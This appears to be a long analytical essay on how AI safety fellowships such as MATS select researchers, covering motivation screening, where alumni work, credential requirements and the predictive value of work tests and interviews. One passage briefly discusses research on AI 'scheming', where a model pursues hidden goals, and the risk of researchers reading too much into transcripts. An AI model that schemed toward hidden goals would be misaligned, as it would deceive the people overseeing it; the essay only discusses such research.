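Habryka and Kidd both think people can often learn strategy and research taste on the job. Kidd says that MATS has repeatedly offered workshops and reading groups on strategy, but that fellows have shown less interest in them than in its seminars. He also expects mentors to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over routine experiments. Habryka worries mainly about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about existential risk, a problem that reading groups are unlikely to fix.

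Part of his argument is that selection gets harder as a field grows. Suppose 300 applicants care about the risk and 700 don't, and an interview passes 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. Then 270 who care and 140 who don't will pass, so about two-thirds of those who pass care. If the programme becomes prestigious, another 1,000 people who don't care might apply, and coaching might raise the pass rate for all 1,700 who don't care to 60%. Then 1,020 of them would pass alongside the same 270, and the same interview would be a poor guide to motivation because only about a fifth of those who pass would care.

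Kidd answered that MATS hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower its standards. That addresses Habryka's related worry that people who feel shut out will campaign to get in, but it doesn't address coaching, because an applicant who successfully fakes an interest has no reason to complain.

A third commenter, who has mentored at MATS, wasn't convinced that caring about existential risk should be a key criterion for technical researchers. This person preferred people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works, and saw concern about risk as only sometimes a useful proxy for that. By this standard, the commenter found most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session shallow. The commenter had once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety. It produced only a few blog posts, but the commenter thought it had helped later. Fellows today have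 a strong incentive to produce something an employer can recognise, even if their mentor would rather they spent the time thinking.

Habryka responded quite warmly, explaining that his remark about caring was mostly about whom he and like-minded mentors would want to hire. He held this view much less strongly for the field as a whole, and could imagine being excited about a programme devoted to understanding intelligence.

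The commenter proposes selecting for the first meaning of interest, curiosity, instead of the third or fourth. Some mentors already do something similar. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, lists clarity of reasoning as his main criterion for choosing MATS fellows. His stream is mainly for people with strong mathematical backgrounds who have read his work on how agents form coalitions and find it interesting. Deep curiosity is an attractive criterion because it is hard to fake for three months. But someone who mainly wants to understand intelligence could pursue that just as well by helping to build more intelligent systems.

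### Where alumni work

The strongest practical reason to care about motivation is that safety fellows may move into capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. Much of what they learn is equally useful there, and AI companies pay very well for it. Someone who doesn't think the risk is serious has little reason to turn down such a job.

In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, one commenter describes having helped MIRI with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on anyone was on a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, the participant left a job outside ML to work on capabilities at OpenAI. This is a problem for screening on interest, because the participant would presumably have passed such a screen on the last day of the workshop. The participant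 either never had the willingness to let the belief guide their choice of job, or lost it afterwards.

Kidd estimates that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at the leading AI companies. About 80% work on AI safety, including 22% who do so at for-profit companies. The remaining 18% or so do something else, and some of them may work on capabilities elsewhere, for example at start-ups that build training environments for AI companies. Kidd knew of two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety circles, compared with about 150 organisations promoting safety.

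If these estimates are right, there are 40 alumni in safety for every one working on capabilities at a leading company. Leaving aside what they would all have done without MATS, the programme would then do more harm than good only if the average capabilities researcher did over 40 times as much damage as the average safety researcher did good. That condition is hard to meet, but it can't be ruled out, since a single very talented person might speed up a company's progress a lot.

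The 22% at companies are more controversial. Kidd first wrote that 27% were at the leading AI companies, and the former workshop recruiter replied that he would find that figure very alarming in Kidd's position. Kidd then corrected himself, saying that 27% was the share of alumni in AI safety who work at for-profit companies, or 22% of all alumni. He acknowledged the worry that such work is "safetywashing", which makes a company look responsible without making its systems much safer, but on the whole he disagreed. If all 22% did more harm than good, there would be 58 helpful alumni and 24 harmful ones in every hundred, and the case for the programme would be much less clear.

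Whether safety work at a company helps or harms depends partly on the project. One commenter argued that training models to lie less and follow security rules makes real misbehaviour easier to spot, because at present a model's lie could just be an ordinary fault. Another expected most such work to look more like training a model to navigate Wikipedia. The company could describe this as a way to reduce false statements, but it would mainly make the model more useful. Two fellows with equally good intentions could take these two jobs, and only one of them might be reducing risk.

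Kidd's figures don't show that the fellows who leave are the unconcerned ones. MATS has several years of mission-alignment ratings and knows where many alumni work, so it could check whether low-rated fellows are more likely to move into capabilities work. Only 2% of alumni work in capabilities, so MATS might have a dozen cases at most, which is too few for a precise answer but perhaps enough to reveal a very large difference.

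### Broader wording in recruitment

Anthropic says a good fit for its July 2026 fellowship would be someone "motivated by making sure AI is safe and beneficial for society as a whole". For the AI safety workstream, it adds that particularly good candidates are motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but neither motivation is mandatory.

The second phrase shows that Anthropic still asks its safety fellows about catastrophe. The first is broader because the general list has to suit more kinds of people. Anthropic started the fellowship for AI safety research and has expanded it to security, economics and societal impacts, reinforcement learning, and the performance of ML systems. An economist studying how AI affects wages could easily meet the broad description without having any opinion about extinction.

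The expansion matters more than the wording. Expertise in reinforcement learning or in running models efficiently is at least as useful for capabilities as for safety. The only motivation Anthropic mentions in its criteria for all fellows is wanting AI to benefit society, which excludes hardly anybody because almost anyone who works on AI could honestly say the same.

Kidd's early description of the ideal MATS applicant was more specific. The applicant would have strong motivation to pursue a career in alignment research, "particularly to reduce global catastrophic risk". MATS has since changed its full name from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars to Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. A name is weak evidence of a programme's priorities, but "security" suggests that MATS also welcomes people who worry more about hackers than about AI systems escaping human control.

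### Shared belief and a narrow field

The opposite worry is that people in AI safety already agree with one another too much. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose members often live, work and socialise together in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. They rely on a small group of funders, many with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. One of them, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said academics once viewed the field with the kind of suspicion people feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

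Transformer also describes a paper on AI "scheming", in which a model pursues hidden goals of its own. The paper compares this research with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers read more into the animals' signs than was there. A fellow who expects models to scheme could likewise read too much into an ambiguous transcript. A colleague who doubts the idea would be more likely to ask whether the model had misunderstood its instructions. If the programme admits only people who expect models to scheme, there may be nobody on the project who thinks to ask this.

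But close-knit groups work quickly, which matters if powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and Transformer accepts that speed is useful. Researchers who believe that lives depend on a safety method also have a strong reason to find out whether it works. Kidd has said that MATS tries to avoid an echo chamber by choosing some mentors for diversity and by putting people who disagree with one another on the committee that selects mentors.

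The narrowness that Transformer describes comes mostly from personal networks, not from tests of belief. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take somebody he already knows. Asking applicants about the arguments for AI risk could open the field to more people than relying on personal networks does, because a student in Lagos who has never met an AI safety researcher can still read the arguments and explain them well.

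The effect depends on which belief a programme asks for. If it wants people who think AI might cause a catastrophe and that research could make one less likely, it will exclude researchers who doubt this but still admit people who disagree bitterly about how and when a catastrophe might happen. Scoring applicants against a reference ranking of risks is much stricter, because applicants lose points for believing that the field has its priorities wrong, and some of them will have thought about those priorities harder than anyone else who applied.

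Shared beliefs also don't guarantee good conduct. Ngo has criticised effective altruists for constantly using "value-aligned" as a test of whom to ally with. He suggests that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, may have been extremely well aligned with most of the movement's stated principles. Ngo thinks he lacked the ordinary ethics that the movement took for granted. Asking applicants about AI risk wouldn't reveal that lack, but speaking to a former supervisor might.

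## The argument that credentials shut out strong candidates

People who criticise how AI safety selects its researchers often argue from three premises:

1. A substantial number of people without the usual credentials could do excellent safety research.
2. Programmes and employers turn these people away because they lack credentials.
3. The field loses more by turning them away than selectors save by screening cheaply.

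The argument assumes that more than a few strong candidates lack credentials, that selectors reject them for that reason, and that finding them is worth the selectors' time. If hardly any such people exist, the field loses little. If selectors reject them for weak programming, caring less about degrees won't help them. And if finding them takes more of the selectors' time than their research would be worth, a crude filter is the right choice, even though it rejects some strong candidates.

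### Researchers without the usual credentials

Chris Olah has no degree. He left university to support an acquaintance whom Toronto police had wrongly accused of making bombs, and later won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave people under 20 money to pursue ambitious projects. According to 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he then spent four years at Google Brain and led OpenAI's interpretability team before leaving to help start Anthropic. *AI safety researcher career review* adds two more examples: Catherine Olsson, who went from a doctorate on computational models of human vision to jobs at OpenAI, Google Brain and Anthropic, and Daniel Ziegler, who thinks many others could follow his six-week route into OpenAI.

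Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution that people from every walk of life have gone through the programme and found jobs or founded companies. He said that about 20% of MATS fellows have no bachelor's degree, while about 15% already have a PhD. The share without a degree is too large to dismiss as a few prodigies.

Olah himself raises the best objection. People often email him to ask whether they should go to university, and he thinks almost all of them should, because working alone takes a lot of self-discipline and most people do better with some outside pressure. His test for skipping university is whether someone has already completed a large personal project on their own initiative and can afford to support themselves.

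He also thinks the Thiel Fellowship's approval helped him more than its $100,000. Adults who had opposed his plans accepted them once an institution had backed them. So he started with an unusual credential. Ziegler and Olsson had both got into doctoral programmes, and most of Kidd's 20% are apparently undergraduates, whom a university has already selected. Many of the people in these examples lack only the final certificate, so their success is weak evidence about how a web developer whom no institution has selected would do.

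Level of education was not a consistently strong predictor of mentors' ratings at MATS. But those ratings cover only people who had already been admitted, so they don't settle whether credentials shut out strong candidates either.

Kidd says that fellows with previous research experience do much better on average, and he advises many people to stay in academia. This is consistent with his figures. Research experience is not itself a credential, but most people get it at universities. A degree might add little for someone who has already done research elsewhere and still be worth recommending to someone who hasn't.

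The premise is therefore true of some people, but nobody has good evidence on how many. It is more convincing for experimenters and engineers, whose finished work shows their skill, than for people who would have to choose research questions with little guidance.

### What programmes say and whom they admit

*Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024) makes a strong case that credential requirements exclude capable people in the wider labour market. It calls a degree "more proxy than direct measure" and points out that requiring one disqualifies the 62% of Americans who don't have it. This is harder to argue in AI safety because the main fellowships don't ask for a degree, so a critic has to show that selectors apply an unwritten requirement.

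Selectors can reply that they assess skill, as a DeepMind employee did when others claimed that the company cared too much about credentials. The employee said that the company's interviews tested what people could do and that it would happily hire a self-taught research engineer. But the employee admitted that not every applicant got an interview, so self-taught engineers might be losing out before they could show what they knew. If selectors rely too much on credentials, one would expect them to do so when choosing whom to interview, because they have the least information and time then.

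MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook. One could check this by comparing its applicants with its fellows, but the published figures for the two groups use different categories.

| | Applicants, cohort 9.0 | Fellows, according to Kidd |
|---|---|---|
| No college | 2% | – |
| No bachelor's degree yet | – | 20% |
| Bachelor's level | 35% | – |
| Master's level | 36% | – |
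| Doctoral level | 28% | – |
| PhD completed | – | about 15% |

In the applicant figures, MATS probably counted many current students under the degree they were studying for, so an undergraduate would appear at bachelor's level among the applicants but without a bachelor's degree among the fellows. This explains the table better than the idea that MATS favours people without degrees and discriminates against doctorates. MATS reports that in the winter 2023–24 programme, 48% of fellows were studying for a degree, 17% had a master's as their highest qualification and 10% had a PhD.

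These numbers rule out an absolute bar on applicants without degrees, but they don't establish whether such an applicant has worse odds than an equally able one with a degree. MATS could check this fairly easily because it has education levels and grades for thousands of applicants. It could compare how often streams ranked people with similar grades but different education levels. The comparison would still miss any credentialism in the grades themselves.

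Returning applicants provide some evidence about mistaken rejections. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants in summer 2026. Among Empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%. MATS concludes that streams didn't see the two groups very differently at that point, but those rates mean returning applicants were about 1.8 times as likely to be ranked.

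Some of them had presumably been good enough the first time. Others had improved, and people who reapply after a rejection are probably more able or more determined than those who give up. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes its writer's rejections in earlier rounds. The writer first wondered whether applying to more mentors would have helped, but later decided that the main problem had been a lack of exciting AI safety research experience, which would make the earlier rejections reasonable.

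*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that programmes may lose many of their most promising applicants for "quite random reasons", because even the best assessments are only moderately correlated with performance. That is plausible, but it is not a complaint about credentials. Random mistakes also affect people with doctorates, and a programme could make many of them without giving credentials any weight. To support the premise, mistakes would have to affect people without credentials more often than equally able people who have them.

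### Employers who dropped degree requirements

Research on other employers suggests how much to infer from a job advertisement that doesn't ask for a degree. Sigelman and colleagues, from the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, studied 11,300 roles for which large American firms had removed a degree requirement in 2014 or later. (A role was one occupation at one employer.) They used online career histories to see whom the firms hired before and after the change.

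Firms dropped the bachelor's degree requirement for only 3.6% of all roles, and in those roles the share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points. The researchers estimate that the change helped about 97,000 people in a year with 77 million hires, or fewer than 1 in 700.

The firms fell into three groups:

| Group | Share of firms | What happened after the requirement went | Examples |
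|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 37% | The share of hires without a degree rose by nearly 20% | Walmart, Apple |
| In name only | 45% | Little changed | Amazon, Oracle |
| Backsliders | 18% | The share rose at first, then fell back | Uber, Nike |

Sigelman and colleagues explain that a hiring manager compares candidates with one another, not with the minimum requirements in the advertisement. If two people seem equally good and only one has a degree, choosing that one feels safer. The manager also has to fill an expensive vacancy quickly, and checking skills properly is hard work. Both pressures are stronger in a fellowship with thousands of applications, so its selectors could easily favour degrees without intending to.

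Tech firms were overrepresented in the group that changed in name only. This may not reflect badly on AI companies, because firms in that group had started out hiring somewhat more people without degrees than the others. Sigelman and colleagues suggest that managers at these firms had never enforced the requirement strictly and may already have hired most of the suitable candidates, so removing it made little difference. A fellowship that has always admitted people without degrees could be in the same position.

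In the same study, workers without degrees at the firms that changed most had a retention rate 10 percentage points higher than that of colleagues with degrees. Retention is an imperfect measure of performance, since people without degrees may stay because other employers won't consider them. Still, the higher rate would be surprising if these firms had lowered their standards and hired people who couldn't do the jobs.

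More recent figures look similar. BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* cites a 2026 survey of 2,000 American employers, in which 23% had removed degree requirements from some roles in the previous three years and another 20% were removing them. It also reports a study of more than 1,000 large employers, where removing the requirement raised the share of hires with non-degree credentials by only 2 percentage points.

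*Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026) recommends that employers learn to use non-degree credentials as validated signals of skill. This would help people who have a certificate and no degree, but not people who have neither. AI safety has arguably made a similar shift, since a completed fellowship now partly replaces a doctorate as a signal of skill.

### Experienced people from other professions

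In 2026, two rounds of interviews looked at how professionals from other fields fare when they try to move into AI safety. The larger round covered 18 people making a serious attempt to enter and seven who led organisations or worked on recruitment. Those trying to enter averaged 15 years' experience, and 13 interviewees called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

One senior candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders, and a work trial. Another finished weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what was in them. Nine candidates didn't know which achievements employers wanted to see. One of them, who had a decade of experience in product management, had been told to show initiative by building something, but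 nobody could say what kind of project would count.

Experienced candidates from other fields have plenty of credentials, but selectors don't seem to recognise those credentials. Three organisations said they found it difficult to interpret credentials from outside the field, and five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Several people told a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees are too rigid for AI work. In that worker's experience, public health staff constantly have to make decisions about new problems with too little information.

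Transformer describes a field in which young researchers can find training and funding and publish their work without leaving the AI safety community. A newcomer's doctorate, company title or journal article may therefore count for less than a fellowship or a post on the right forum. If so, the premise that credentials shut out strong candidates is partly right but badly worded, because some of these candidates lose out by having the wrong credentials. A selector who ignored degrees completely could still turn them away.

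However, the interviews have serious limits as evidence about researchers. Most of the candidates volunteered after reading an article about problems with the field's recruitment, which is likely to attract people who have had bad experiences. The analysis combined candidates who had found jobs with those who were still looking. Many were also seeking work in operations, policy or communications, where newcomers can't show their ability with a successful experiment.

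Employers may also have reason to be cautious about credentials. One organisation found that some candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background excelled. Relying on outside credentials or rejecting everybody with an unfamiliar background would have led it to the wrong people.

### Place, money and age

Many capable people face obstacles unrelated to credentials. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, an older set of conversations, Adam Shimi of AI Safety Camp said that people need a visa to stay in the San Francisco Bay Area or the UK, where most of the organisations are, and that funding is hard to get without personal recommendations. He proposed a centre in the EU that could, among other things, evaluate people from outside British and American social circles.

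Visa rules also affect who gets the credentials. In September 2025, a report by the Presidents' Alliance and Shorelight, a company that recruits international students, found that the United States refuses student visas to applicants from the Global South at disproportionately high rates. Shorelight would gain from looser rules, and the data cover all students rather than AI researchers. But a student in Lagos who loses a place at an American university because of a visa refusal also loses the degree, the supervisor and the reference that would have come with it. A selector who later prefers the American degree is treating the visa decision as evidence of the student's ability, probably without realising it.

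Some hiring processes add practical obstacles. When a work test requires several days in person, candidates outside a few cities have to arrange travel, visas and time off before they know whether they will get the job. MATS prefers its fellows to attend in person but will consider exceptional people for taking part remotely, so applicants who can't travel have to be better than those who can.

Money matters most during preparation. People who take an unpaid course such as ARENA's or study alone need savings, or a job that leaves them some energy in the evenings. At least three of the experienced professionals had given up stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three others said they could afford the attempt but knew people who couldn't, and three had received transition grants or paid fellowships. Seven came to feel unable to keep investing in the move.

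The large fellowships remove much of this problem for people who get in. For autumn 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month as well as housing, meals and travel. But applicants still have to pay rent while they become competitive, and Kidd says similar research experience before applying is a great advantage. If that experience was unpaid, selecting for it partly means selecting people who had savings to live on.

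There is less evidence about age. Kidd says the median fellow is 27, the youngest are 18 and the oldest in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. MATS has not published its applicants' ages with these figures, so the low median could mean that few older people apply. A 45-year-old parent, for example, may be unable to spend three months in Berkeley even if the programme would welcome her.

Kidd thinks young people have an advantage because AI tools are so new that nobody has decades of experience with them, but he also sees huge demand for experienced people. Both may be true in different jobs. A young engineer might be better at getting an agent to run fifty experiments overnight, while an older one might be better at noticing that the team should stop after the first few. Selecting applicants mainly for recent ML projects would miss the older engineer.

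The data on gender show more clearly whether the imbalance comes from applications or from selection. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026) covers applicants to four rounds who stated their gender. Across all four rounds, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men met the mentors' standard, a negligible difference. Yet women made up only 31% of these applicants in summer 2026, up from 24% in cohort 7.0. Most of the imbalance therefore arises before anyone reads an application. The same could be true of people without degrees, if they read about postgraduate-level research and decide not to apply. Changing how selectors treat credentials would help them only once they heard about the change and applied.

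### What a credential requirement costs

Suppose 2,000 people apply to a fellowship and 200 of them are strong. Of the strong applicants, 60% hold some credential, such as a published paper, compared with 25% of the rest.

| | Hold the credential | Don't hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Others | 450 | 1,350 | 1,800 |
| All applicants | 570 | 1,430 | 2,000 |
| Share who are strong | 21% | 6% | 10% |

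Requiring the credential leaves 570 applicants, 120 of them strong, and rejects another 80 strong applicants without anyone reading what they wrote. It also saves reviewers a lot of work. If a proper review takes an hour, reviewing the applicants with the credential takes 570 hours, or just under five hours for each strong applicant. Reviewing the other 1,430 would take about 18 hours for each strong applicant.

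Eighteen hours is not much time to spend finding a good researcher, who would work nearly 500 hours during a twelve-week programme and perhaps for decades afterwards. But finding her helps only if the fellowship has a place for her. With 120 places and perfect reviewers, the fellowship could fill every place with a strong applicant whether or not it required the credential.

In that case, the requirement mainly changes which kinds of people get in. Suppose 40 of the 200 strong applicants come from outside computing, from psychology or biology for instance, and only 10 of those 40 hold the credential. People from outside computing would make up 20% of the strong applicants without the requirement and about 8% with it. The cohort would be just as strong by the fellowship's own standard, but it would contain fewer people who could design an experiment on human judges or say whether a model's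 advice about a virus was dangerous.

A credential usually certifies a recognised set of skills, and Olah's early career shows why that might shut out strong candidates. He thinks much of his early contribution came from explaining complicated ideas with good illustrations. He was neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about ML, but for a while he may have been the best person in the world at combining the two. He argues that society trains people well for a few recognised sets of skills, and that someone with an unusual and useful combination can often do more because they have so little competition.

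Strong applicants also differ in how strong they are. If reviewers could rank them perfectly, and the very best were no more likely than the rest to hold the credential, the requirement would exclude 48 of the 120 best applicants. The fellowship would have to fill their places with people ranked between 121st and 200th.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Real reviewers are much less accurate, which can make the credential worth requiring. Suppose they pass 80% of strong applicants and 10% of the others, whether or not the applicants hold the credential.

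| | Strong applicants passed | Others passed | Share of passes who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the credential | 96 | 45 | 68% |
| Without it | 64 | 135 | 32% |
| Everybody | 160 | 180 | 47% |

The fellowship will get about 56 strong fellows if it fills its 120 places at random from everybody who passed, and about 82 if it first requires the credential. The requirement wrongly excludes 80 strong applicants but still produces a stronger cohort, because reviewers mistakenly pass so many of the 1,350 weaker applicants who don't hold the credential.

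This is probably the hardest case for critics of credentials to answer, but it depends heavily on the invented figures. If only 30% of strong applicants and 25% of the rest held the credential, 52% of the credential holders who passed would be strong, compared with 47% of everyone who passed. The requirement would then barely improve the odds while excluding 140 of the 200 strong applicants. What matters most is therefore how well a credential separates strong applicants from weak ones, and nobody in AI safety has measured this on an unselected group of applicants.

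The case also changes if the programme can grow, because requiring the credential then reduces the number of strong fellows as well as the kinds. With 240 places, the fellowship that requires the credential has only 141 people who passed, so it must leave 99 places empty or lower its standard. If it drops the requirement but still takes people with the credential first, it can fill those 99 places with people who passed but lack the credential, and gain about 32 strong fellows.

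*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, based on its author's unpublished research, that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. The author infers that this selectivity risks losing promising people. Kidd says that MATS has doubled in size every year and that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, so the number of places is not fixed in the long run.

But some empty places may be unusable because supervisors are scarce. Kidd believed that one manager in alignment science at Anthropic had 18 direct reports. In the example, all 99 extra fellows would need supervision, including the 67 or so who weren't strong.

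Better review of applications would reduce programmes' reliance on credentials more than a different attitude to degrees would. If reviewers could pass nearly all the strong applicants and hardly any of the others, they would have little reason to look at credentials. MATS's results don't suggest that programmes are near this point. MATS reports that mentors' average ratings of fellows were between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts, with no visible improvement when it centralised part of its review. It concludes that the quality of fellows depends more on who applies than on how it grades applicants. Mentors may instead be rating fellows against the rest of their cohort, in which case the averages would stay level even if every cohort were better than the last.

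### The defence of credentials

Credentials save reviewers time. A reviewer can find a degree on a CV in seconds, but needs longer to judge a research idea from an unfamiliar field. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Estimates of how long reviewers spend on a CV range from 30 seconds to five minutes, and at five minutes each, those applications would take about 56 hours.

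Credentials are also relatively hard to fake, which matters more now that a language model can write an application. Recruiters describe CVs that match the advertised job too precisely to be genuine, and applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed when phoned. A university can confirm whether it awarded a degree. Although that doesn't show that the graduate understood much, a selector at least knows that several people who weren't trying to get her a fellowship examined her work over several years.

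Comparability is a weaker advantage, because the same degree can mean very different things at two universities. A degree still gives reviewers some common scale for comparing two strangers. Without that scale, they may fall back on whatever they find familiar, which could easily be worse for outsiders. A person can get a mathematics degree in hundreds of cities without knowing anybody in AI safety, but a reference from inside the field requires knowing someone there.

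Olah's career supports this defence as much as it supports the critics. The Thiel Fellowship was a formal competition, and winning it gave him something other people would respect when he was a teenager without a degree. Later, he sometimes spent a week writing an email to a researcher he wanted to work with. He says that thoughtful emails often succeed because 99% of the emails he receives are terrible. But this informal route has its own entry requirements, because a person has to know which researchers to write to, understand their work well enough to say something interesting and have a week to spare.

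This shows that removing credentials doesn't automatically make selection fairer, since something else will take their place, though it doesn't show that the credentials selectors use are good. A selector who stops looking at degrees and asks trusted friends instead relies less on credentials but may well become more closed to outsiders. Whether a direct test of the work can avoid both problems depends on the resources it requires and how well it predicts performance.

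### Disagreements about facts and about what the field needs

Much of this dispute is factual. People disagree about how many strong applicants lack credentials, whether selectors treat those applicants worse than equally able applicants with credentials, and how accurate the later stages of review are. MATS could answer some of these questions with data it already has. To answer others, a programme would have to admit some people it would normally reject and see how they did.

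Better data wouldn't settle everything, because people also disagree about what they are selecting for. An employer who expects very powerful AI within two years will want people who can contribute this month. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone with that expectation might think there was no time to write papers. Such an employer would have even less time to spend a year training a promising biologist. An employer who expects the work to last twenty years has good reason to train her, even if she contributes nothing for the first six months.

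Two employers could agree on how good an applicant is now and how good she will become, and still make opposite decisions. If one needs someone who can do the job immediately, it may be reasonable to reject her for having no ML papers, since that may be decent evidence that she doesn't yet have the skills the job requires.

People also disagree about how much variety matters. Someone who thinks the main research agendas are sound will mostly want more good experimenters, and won't mind if they all come from the same dozen departments. Someone who suspects that the field has overlooked an important problem will want people with different training, even if the cohort is slightly weaker as a result. They therefore also disagree about who counts as "strong". A psychologist who is a poor ML engineer but an excellent judge of experiments on people would be among the 200 for one of them and among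 the 1,800 for the other.

In the example with 240 places, dropping the requirement brings in about 32 more strong fellows along with 67 weaker ones. Both sides could agree on every number and still disagree about whether to drop it. A programme that exists to bring new people into the field might gladly accept that tradeoff, but a team of six with one overworked supervisor would be right to refuse it.

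## Tests, trials and other replacements for credentials

Selectors could rely less on credentials by giving applicants a sample of the work to do, asking them all the same interview questions, having a language model grade their application forms, or taking some of them on for a trial of a few months.

### Work tests and structured interviews

In a work test, applicants do a piece of the job and the employer grades the result. In a structured interview, everyone answers the same job-related questions, such as "Tell me about a time when an experiment gave a result you didn't believe", and interviewers mark the answers on a scale they agreed on beforehand. An unstructured interview is more like a conversation, so two applicants may talk about different things.

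In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues compare their revised estimates of how well common hiring methods predict job performance with the 1998 estimates that psychologists had long relied on.

| Method | Correlation, 1998 | Correlation, revised | Chance of picking the better of two applicants | Black–White gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
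| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.54 |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.23 | 57% | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% | 0.49 |

The percentages are converted from the revised correlations, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The gaps are in standard deviations, and White people score higher on average in every row.

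According to Sackett and colleagues, the 1998 figures were too high mainly because reviewers had overcorrected for range restriction. In about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested people who already held the job and had been hired by some other method. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the spread of such people's scores is usually at least 90% of the spread among applicants, so the figures need little correction.

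Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking "flawed and misleading", partly because a difference between two methods might only reflect different amounts of range restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries*, agree that current employees' scores can be severely restricted, but think this is uncommon. They also say the averages can help employers choose methods but shouldn't be read as a forecast for any one employer.

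The dispute doesn't matter much for a fellowship, because structured interviews and work tests predict performance better than unstructured interviews and years of experience on both the old and the new figures. It is less clear whether structured interviews are better than work tests, since the two sets of figures rank them in opposite orders. Results for structured interviews also vary a lot, with most correlations between 0.18 and 0.66. Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence*, give a likely reason, which is that an interview is a method and can measure almost any ability. A structured interview about teamwork may be a poor measure of research taste, however carefully the interviewers mark it.

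Sackett and colleagues warn that work tests suit jobs for which people arrive already trained. This is a problem for a fellowship, because a physicist with no ML experience will fail a test of fine-tuning a language model even if the fellowship could teach her how to do it. It would be fairer to explain an experiment to her in full and ask her what to do next. An advantage of work tests is that people can practise for them, and a programme can tell a rejected applicant what to work on.

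Work sample tests may also exclude more people from some groups than selectors expect. Roth, Bobko and colleagues (2008), in *Work Sample Tests in Personnel Selection*, noted a general belief that ethnic differences on these tests were comparatively small. If the average scores of White and Black applicants differ by 0.67 standard deviations, a pass mark that 20% of White applicants reach would admit only about 6.5% of Black applicants. With the gap of 0.23 for structured interviews, it would admit about 14%. The data come largely from American employers, and the gaps could be quite different for research tests taken worldwide.

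Cognitive tests have the largest gap and may add little. When Sackett and colleagues combined six methods, the combination correlated with performance at 0.61 with a cognitive test and 0.56 without one. This is a reason to be cautious about the short reasoning test MATS added for January 2027. But cognitive tests have traditionally predicted learning particularly well, and a fellowship is partly training.

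The main drawback of structured interviews is the time they take. If two interviewers had spent an hour with each of the 804 people who reached stream review at MATS in summer 2026, the interviews would have taken about 1,600 interviewer-hours. Interviewing only the 189 people whom streams ranked would have taken under 400, but by that stage a programme has already made most of its rejections by a quicker method.

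### The research-taste test

MATS has used a work test to assess research taste, an ability that is especially hard to see on a CV. Applicants evaluated an imaginary line of research, the "nanobot scenario", and graders put them in one of four tiers. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* analyses results for 393 of the roughly 394 people who took the test in summer 2026.

| Result | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
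|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Cheated with AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The test predicted rankings with an AUC of 0.634, compared with 0.624 for the application score among the same people. MATS concludes that the test doesn't add a dramatic amount, but the two scores had a correlation of only 0.03, so together they should predict rankings better than either does alone. A rough calculation gives a combined AUC of about 0.68, which would be a decent improvement from a test that took about an hour and a half in its autumn version.

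The bigger problem is that the mentors saw the results. A mentor who reads "Exceeds expectations" on an application may rank the applicant because of it, so even a worthless test could appear to predict rankings. Nobody can yet say whether people who did well on the test go on to choose better research questions.

Test-takers had higher application scores than people who didn't take the test (2.68 against 2.25). MATS thinks this difference makes the test look better than it is. It is hard to see why it would, because the AUC compares test-takers only with one another, and their test scores were almost unrelated to their application scores.

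### An outside check on the application score

MATS's application score was almost unrelated to results on a five-hour take-home test, with a correlation of about 0.05 among the 87 people who finished. Megastream, the stream that set the test, is run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI and invited about 80 to 112 applicants to take it. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* calls the comparison its cleanest external check and interprets it as a null result.

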